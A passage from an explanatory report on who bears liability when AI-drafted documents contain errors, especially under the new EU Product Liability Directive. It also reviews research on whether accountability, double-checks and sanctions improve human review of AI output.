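| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption could matter most for AI. Claimants have to show that a defect or causal link is likely, but they do not have to explain how the model works or why that makes the case difficult to prove.

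EU directives need national laws to put them into effect, and many governments are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished by late summer (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government still had not submitted a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

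The national versions also differ. Finland and Sweden propose wording that might make the last presumption easier to obtain, and Reed Smith thinks this wording may conflict with the directive. An injured patient's position could therefore depend on the country for some time.

### Losses the directive does not cover

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and damage to data, unless the data is used for work at all. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so Moffatt could not have used it to recover an air fare, and a client who lost a case because of an invented precedent could not use it to recover the resulting financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under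 their own brand, which will be liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. JPMorgan, the American bank, leaves losses caused by its agent with the customer.

A second gap may affect AI-drafted text in particular. Information is not a product under the directive, so it does not cover the contents of an e-book, for example. One newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that this bad health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

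A vendor could argue that a wrong dose in a letter is also information. The patient could answer that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, while the drafting software produced the wrong dose itself, in performing the function the hospital bought it for. The patient's argument seems stronger for a specialised medical tool than for a general chatbot, but courts have not yet decided the point under the new rules.

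The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including against deployers, by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presuming that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook.

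The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight, but it does not set up a scheme to compensate people for harm. A person who loses a job or a loan because of an AI error must mostly rely on national law, data protection law or anti-discrimination rules.

### When a professional stands between product and client

American product law has long had a special rule for prescription drugs. A manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn by informing the doctor, known as a "learned intermediary", and does not have to warn the patient directly. The reasoning is that patients can get the drug only through a doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the drug's risks against its benefits. If the manufacturer adequately warned the doctor and the doctor ignored the warning, the patient's claim is mainly against the doctor.

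AI vendors can make a similar argument about a doctor who signs a letter or a lawyer who files a brief. The argument is strongest when the professional can check the output without understanding the model, as when a doctor compares a dose with the prescription record.

The comparison is weaker for a diagnosis or a risk score. A drug's label lists known side effects, often with their frequency, which doctors can use to choose between treatments. They learn almost nothing about a particular case from the warning "AI can make mistakes". If the vendor also keeps the prompt secret and changes the model without notice, the doctor has even less information. A vendor should have to disclose the kinds of error its tool makes, and how often, before it can fairly rely on the doctor's judgement. The RISE Act would impose a similar condition. Even in drug cases, the rule concerns only warnings and does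 not generally excuse a defective design.

Under the European directive, by contrast, a third party's mistake does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person. A reviewer who misses a defect may also be liable, but the vendor remains liable. The vendor can try to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards if national law allows it.

### Contracts and advertising

Companies also use contracts to decide who bears the cost of errors. In the version that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI's terms for individual users outside Europe required them to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. OpenAI also told users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. For most claims, the terms capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service over the previous twelve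 months.

Business customers typically get more protection, but not against wrong answers. In its commercial terms of the same period, Anthropic promised to defend paying customers against claims that the output infringed copyright or other intellectual property. That promise would not help a hospital that relied on an invented drug dose.

Advertising can leave a different impression. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, while those terms were in force, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert. Few people expect to have to verify every answer an expert gives them. A vendor would create a similar contrast if it promised hospitals letters that are "ready to sign in seconds" while its contract required doctors to check every line.

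In the EU, such promises may count against the company, because courts consider how a manufacturer presents a product when they decide how safe it should be. A contract cannot limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the directive, but it can largely determine who pays in the end, because a vendor and a hospital may agree how to divide the cost.

### One wrong dose

Suppose a woman with arthritis takes 10 mg of methotrexate once a week. After a hospital stay, a vendor's tool, built on another company's model, drafts a discharge letter that lists her dose as 10 mg once a day. A hospital doctor signs it. Her family doctor copies the dose into a new prescription, and after nine days she returns to hospital with severe damage to her bone marrow. The tool went on sale after 9 December 2026 in a country that has adopted the directive.

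The signing doctor was probably negligent. Confusing weekly and daily doses of methotrexate is a well-known danger, and the doctor could have opened the prescription record with one click. The doctor may face a disciplinary hearing, although in many countries the patient would claim compensation from the hospital. A doctor in Blake's position has a better excuse.

That excuse would not help the hospital, which would probably be liable either for its doctor's carelessness or for its own. The hospital would be liable as a manufacturer only if it had built the tool, put its name on it or substantially modified it. The family doctor and the pharmacist may also be liable, because both had a chance to question a daily dose.

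To claim against the vendor, the patient must show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but she need not prove carelessness. The vendor could argue that the letter was only information, or that its tool was as safe as anyone could expect. It could not reduce her compensation on the grounds that the doctor had signed the letter. If her losses were €120,000, she could claim the full amount from the vendor. The vendor might then recover half from the hospital if a court found them equally to blame.

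The developer could be liable for a defective component. Its best defence would be that the model worked properly and the vendor's design caused the error, for instance because the vendor had prompted the model to standardise all doses as daily amounts. The directive exempts the maker of a component from liability if the defect comes from the design of the finished product.

In California, AB 316 would stop all of these defendants from arguing that the AI had acted autonomously. The vendor could still argue that the doctor's failure to check was the real cause, and the jury could take that into account.

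### When the logs are missing

All of this assumes that somebody can establish where the daily dose came from. The signed letter would look the same in each of these cases:

| What the logs show | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|
| The notes had the weekly dose, and the model changed it | Vendor and developer |
| The software never sent the note with the dose, and the model filled the gap | Vendor |
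| A nurse had typed "daily" in the notes, and the model copied it | Hospital |
| The draft had the weekly dose, and the doctor changed it by mistake | Doctor and hospital |

To tell the possible causes of an error apart, an investigator needs the notes the software sent, the draft before anyone edited it and a record of the doctor's changes. To decide whether the vendor or the developer was responsible, the investigator also needs the prompt and the model version.

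Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that business systems often record what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt or the documents the software retrieved. Several companies may each hold part of the evidence. Repeating the request later may not help, because the provider may have replaced the model.

A missing log can weaken either the vendor's case or the patient's, depending on whether the law required it. If the law required the tool to keep logs and it could not, the court must presume that the tool was defective. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but those duties are not yet in force, and an ordinary letter-drafting tool may not count as high-risk. If no law required the log, the vendor can say that it has nothing to disclose. The patient would then have to persuade the court that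 proof was excessively difficult and that a defect was likely.

Judges can also draw conclusions from a party's failure to provide evidence. Air Canada was best placed to prove what its bereavement fare would have been, but it offered no evidence. Rivers inferred that the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted the figure Moffatt had heard on the phone.

Hospitals should agree with the vendor on access to logs before they buy a tool. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts give them the information they might need to defend a claim. For a drafting tool, the hospital should store every original draft with the signed letter, and the vendor should keep dated copies of its prompt and a record of model changes. Doctors also benefit from a record of the sources they opened. Without one, a doctor who checked the dose against a wrong entry in the prescription record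 looks the same as one who never checked.

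## Whether being accountable makes reviewers check better

When employers make a named person responsible for AI output, they often count on that person to check it more carefully. A doctor who may later be asked which sources they opened, for example, has a reason to open them. Accountability might improve checking because reviewers expect to justify their decisions, because they officially own the output, or because they could be punished for errors. The evidence is strongest for expecting to justify a decision, though even that evidence is mixed.

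### Expecting to justify a decision

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes in detail the simulated flight used in the best-known experiments. Students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. For some students, a computer aid announced these events and told them what to press. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

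The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used this kind of task to test accountability. They told some students that they would have to justify a particular aspect of their performance afterwards. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors, but those who expected to justify their speed or joystick tracking did not. Similarly, a doctor whose manager asks only how many letters are finished is accountable for output but not for accuracy.

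A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students the researchers had made accountable.

In *Automation bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that the feeling improved their checking.

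One explanation is that pilots already take responsibility for a flight, while students in an experiment have little at stake until somebody gives them a reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some support. Of the 13 studies it compares, the four that found no automation bias all gave experts tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that found the bias used online workers judging matters in which they had no stake or knowledge. Expertise alone does not prevent the bias, though, since planted errors misled the doctors in Pakistan. An employer should expect a smaller gain from making professionals more accountable than the student experiments suggest.

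It also matters whom reviewers must answer to. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability*, students rated simulated employees more accurately when they had to justify their ratings in writing. But accountable students who were told that earlier ratings had been too low gave higher ones. In *The social context of accountability*, people who expected to be held to account rated an interviewer more harshly and less accurately when they knew that a supervisor had a poor opinion of the interviewer. A junior lawyer may likewise find reasons to approve a brief if any delay has to be justified to a partner who is eager to file it.

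In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it encourages careful thought mainly when people learn about it before they form an opinion, do not know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about how they decided. Their conclusion fits the flight experiment, and suggests that a reviewer should answer to somebody who has no stake in whether the output goes out today.

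Interviews with workers in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses suggest that some people already check AI outputs because they expect such questions. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a sales and marketing lead describes having to find reference points "to defend what it has outputted". These habits are self-reported, so the interviews do not show how many errors the extra research catches.

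Reviewers should record their reasons as they work, rather than reconstruct them later. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" cues they expected but that had not been there. Writing reasons down can also serve as a pause, as the experiment with data science students suggested.

### Being named as the owner

Telling people that the decision is theirs seems to achieve less. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which researchers emphasised that participants were responsible for the final choice even if they used an AI tool, but this did not help.

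Liu and Wu (2026) ran the most direct test with doctors in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. In the study, 96 licensed physicians each diagnosed ten written cases. After each diagnosis they saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could change their answer if the advice differed from it. A control group received no statement about responsibility. The other groups each read one of three statements about who would be accountable for the diagnosis, and prompts during the cases reinforced it.

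| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| A reminder of responsibility appears when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to physicians' accuracy, but with only 24 physicians in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10. Equal responsibility made physicians' confidence a significantly worse guide to whether they were right. Their accuracy also seemed to fall, but that difference was not statistically significant.

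The reminder shown when a physician and the AI disagreed significantly improved both measures. It is unclear whether physicians did better because it mentioned responsibility or because it made them look at the case again. The reminder could not help physicians catch mistakes they shared with the AI, because the software moved straight to the next case when their diagnoses matched. Liu and Wu also point out that people may start to ignore the reminder over time.

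Asking for a signature can also make clinicians feel threatened. In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues showed 292 medical students and physicians descriptions of a fictitious system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Participants felt a greater threat to their professional identity when the system required a signature. The experiment measured perceptions, not accuracy, so it isn't evidence that signatures make doctors check worse, but it suggests that some will resent a signature they see as surveillance.

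### When two people check

Employers often add a second person to avoid depending on one. Each person may then make less effort because somebody else is also responsible, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. Skitka's report cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

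In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka tested the idea on the flight task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the map and gauges, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons. Pairs did not make significantly fewer errors than individuals. Across all the crews, people missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

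The "co-pilots" also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so distraction may explain the result just as well as diffusion of responsibility. But real second reviewers usually have other work too. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions did not help, nor did telling students that they must verify the instructions. Explaining the two kinds of automation error to students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help them notice events the aid did not announce.

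Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but rarely did them independently. Most often the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, which is called a primed check. Errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks than with a single nurse's check.

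Nurses made fewer and less serious errors when they double-checked without being required to, according to the patient safety site pslhub.org's summary of the study. They may have asked for help when they were unsure, which would make the check more useful than a routine one. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with.

Other studies suggest how a required check becomes a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each medicine, and calls the checks "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps.

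Together, these hospital studies show that two signatures are poor evidence that two people checked. None of them isolates diffusion of responsibility, because the nurses were also short of time and colleagues, and were familiar with the drugs.

The evidence that double-checking prevents errors is thin. Koyama, Maddox and Li (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies. Three were of high quality, and only one of those showed an improvement. An older trial, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. Westbrook and colleagues timed each double-check at 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If these error rates and this time applied to the same hospital, it would spend about 124 hours on double-checks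 for each error prevented.

An independent check could still be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that a lack of good studies is no reason to abandon independent checks, and recommends using them judiciously. For AI output, this suggests having a second person separately check the few claims that would be dangerous if wrong, rather than requiring a second signature on everything.

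### Punishment and the reporting of errors

There is little experimental evidence on whether the threat of punishment improves review of AI output. A registered trial called *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* is varying people's accountability for an AI forecasting tool's errors, but it is due to run until December 2027. The argument so far rests mainly on experience in other fields.

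In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, to spread such warnings. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

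Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that hospital units with better leadership recorded more drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. If so, punishing the units with the most recorded errors would have penalized honest reporting.

The same reasoning applies to AI drafts, perhaps more strongly, because a model can repeat an error in thousands of documents. If a reviewer admits to nearly approving a letter with a wrongly expanded abbreviation, that may prompt a correction that protects later patients. But reviewers who expect a warning for admitting it have good reason to fix the letter without telling anyone.

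One argument for sanctions is that without them, reviewers lose nothing by approving carelessly. Suppose approving a report unread saves a reviewer an hour, worth €60. If 2% of reports contain a serious error and half of those errors are later discovered, one unread approval in 100 will be caught. A purely selfish reviewer would then check reports only if the penalty exceeded €6,000. Courts have often fined lawyers less than that, though a lawyer may lose more from a damaged reputation.

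An employer can avoid much of this conflict by penalising the skipped check instead of the error. If it inspects the checking record for one approval in ten, a penalty of just over €600, or an equivalent loss of sign-off rights, would deter the same reviewer. This is also fairer, because two people who approve reports unread are equally careless even if only one of the reports turns out to be wrong. Some reviewers will still hide errors that would expose a skipped check, so the employer should reduce the penalty for those who report errors promptly.

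Safety specialists use the term "just culture" for a system that protects people who make honest mistakes but punishes serious misconduct. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting in aviation protects people whose actions were in keeping with their experience and training, but not those responsible for gross negligence or wilful violations. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer who brought the idea into healthcare, distinguishes simple error from risky habits and recklessness.

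A reviewer who compares a dose with the record but misreads a decimal point has made an honest error and deserves support. One who has drifted into checking only unfamiliar drugs has a risky habit and needs coaching and a look at their workload. A reviewer is reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk, for example by approving a stack of letters unopened when they have plenty of time and know that the tool often invents doses. That reviewer can fairly be punished.

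The psychologist James Reason popularised a test for borderline cases: would a similarly trained colleague have done the same in that situation? If so, punishing one person will probably change little. The test has a weakness when a whole office has stopped opening sources, because it then excuses everybody. In that case, the managers who knew about the habit or should have noticed it should be held accountable.

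### What to decide before using the output

These judgements are much easier if everyone knew beforehand what each person had to do. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of research on AI in universities, recommends replacing the phrase "verify AI outputs" with a statement of who must verify which claims against which sources. It also recommends making people's responsibility depend on how much control they have. On that principle, a reviewer who cannot open the accident records should not have to answer for the accident figures.

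Suppose a town council uses a model to draft a report on whether to lower the speed limit near its schools. Nina, a data analyst, and Omar, a road engineer, will review it. Ruth heads the transport department, and Paul manages the drafting tool. Their assignment could look like this:

| Question | What they agree before the model writes the draft |
|---|---|
| Who checks which claims against what? | Nina checks every accident and traffic figure against the police database and the council's traffic counts. Omar checks every cited study and regulation against its full text, and lists what the report must cover before he opens the draft |
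| Who may refuse? | Either reviewer can stop the report. Ruth can overrule them only by giving written reasons |
| Who signs? | Ruth, after reading both reviewers' records and opening the sources behind the main recommendation |
| What do they record? | The prompt, model version and original draft, every change, and the source, passage and result for each claim |
| Who tells those affected about an error? | Ruth tells councillors and residents within two working days |
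| Who corrects the process? | Paul looks for the cause and checks earlier reports for the same error |

Nina and Omar should each have a full day for this and should not see each other's results until they finish. Their right to refuse would mean little if the council had already announced the new limit.

Paul can test the process with planted errors. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call this exercise a reliance drill in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. He should use the results mainly to improve the process, because reviewers who expect a reprimand for every planted error they miss may put their effort into spotting the tests.

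Suppose the draft states that accidents on one street fell from 12 to 9 in the year after a trial of the lower speed limit. Nina opens the police database and finds that the 9 accidents cover only nine months, which is a rate of 12 a year. She marks the claim as contradicted and stops the report, because the recommendation depends on it. If she had approved the figure without opening the database, she would have to answer for that. If the database had been wrong, her check would still have been reasonable, and Paul would need to find a better source for the next report.

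The draft also cites a survey to say that most parents support the change. The claim is neither an accident figure nor a study of road safety, so Nina and Omar might each leave it to the other. The record lists every claim, so Ruth can see that nobody has checked this one. She has to assign it to somebody or remove it before she signs.
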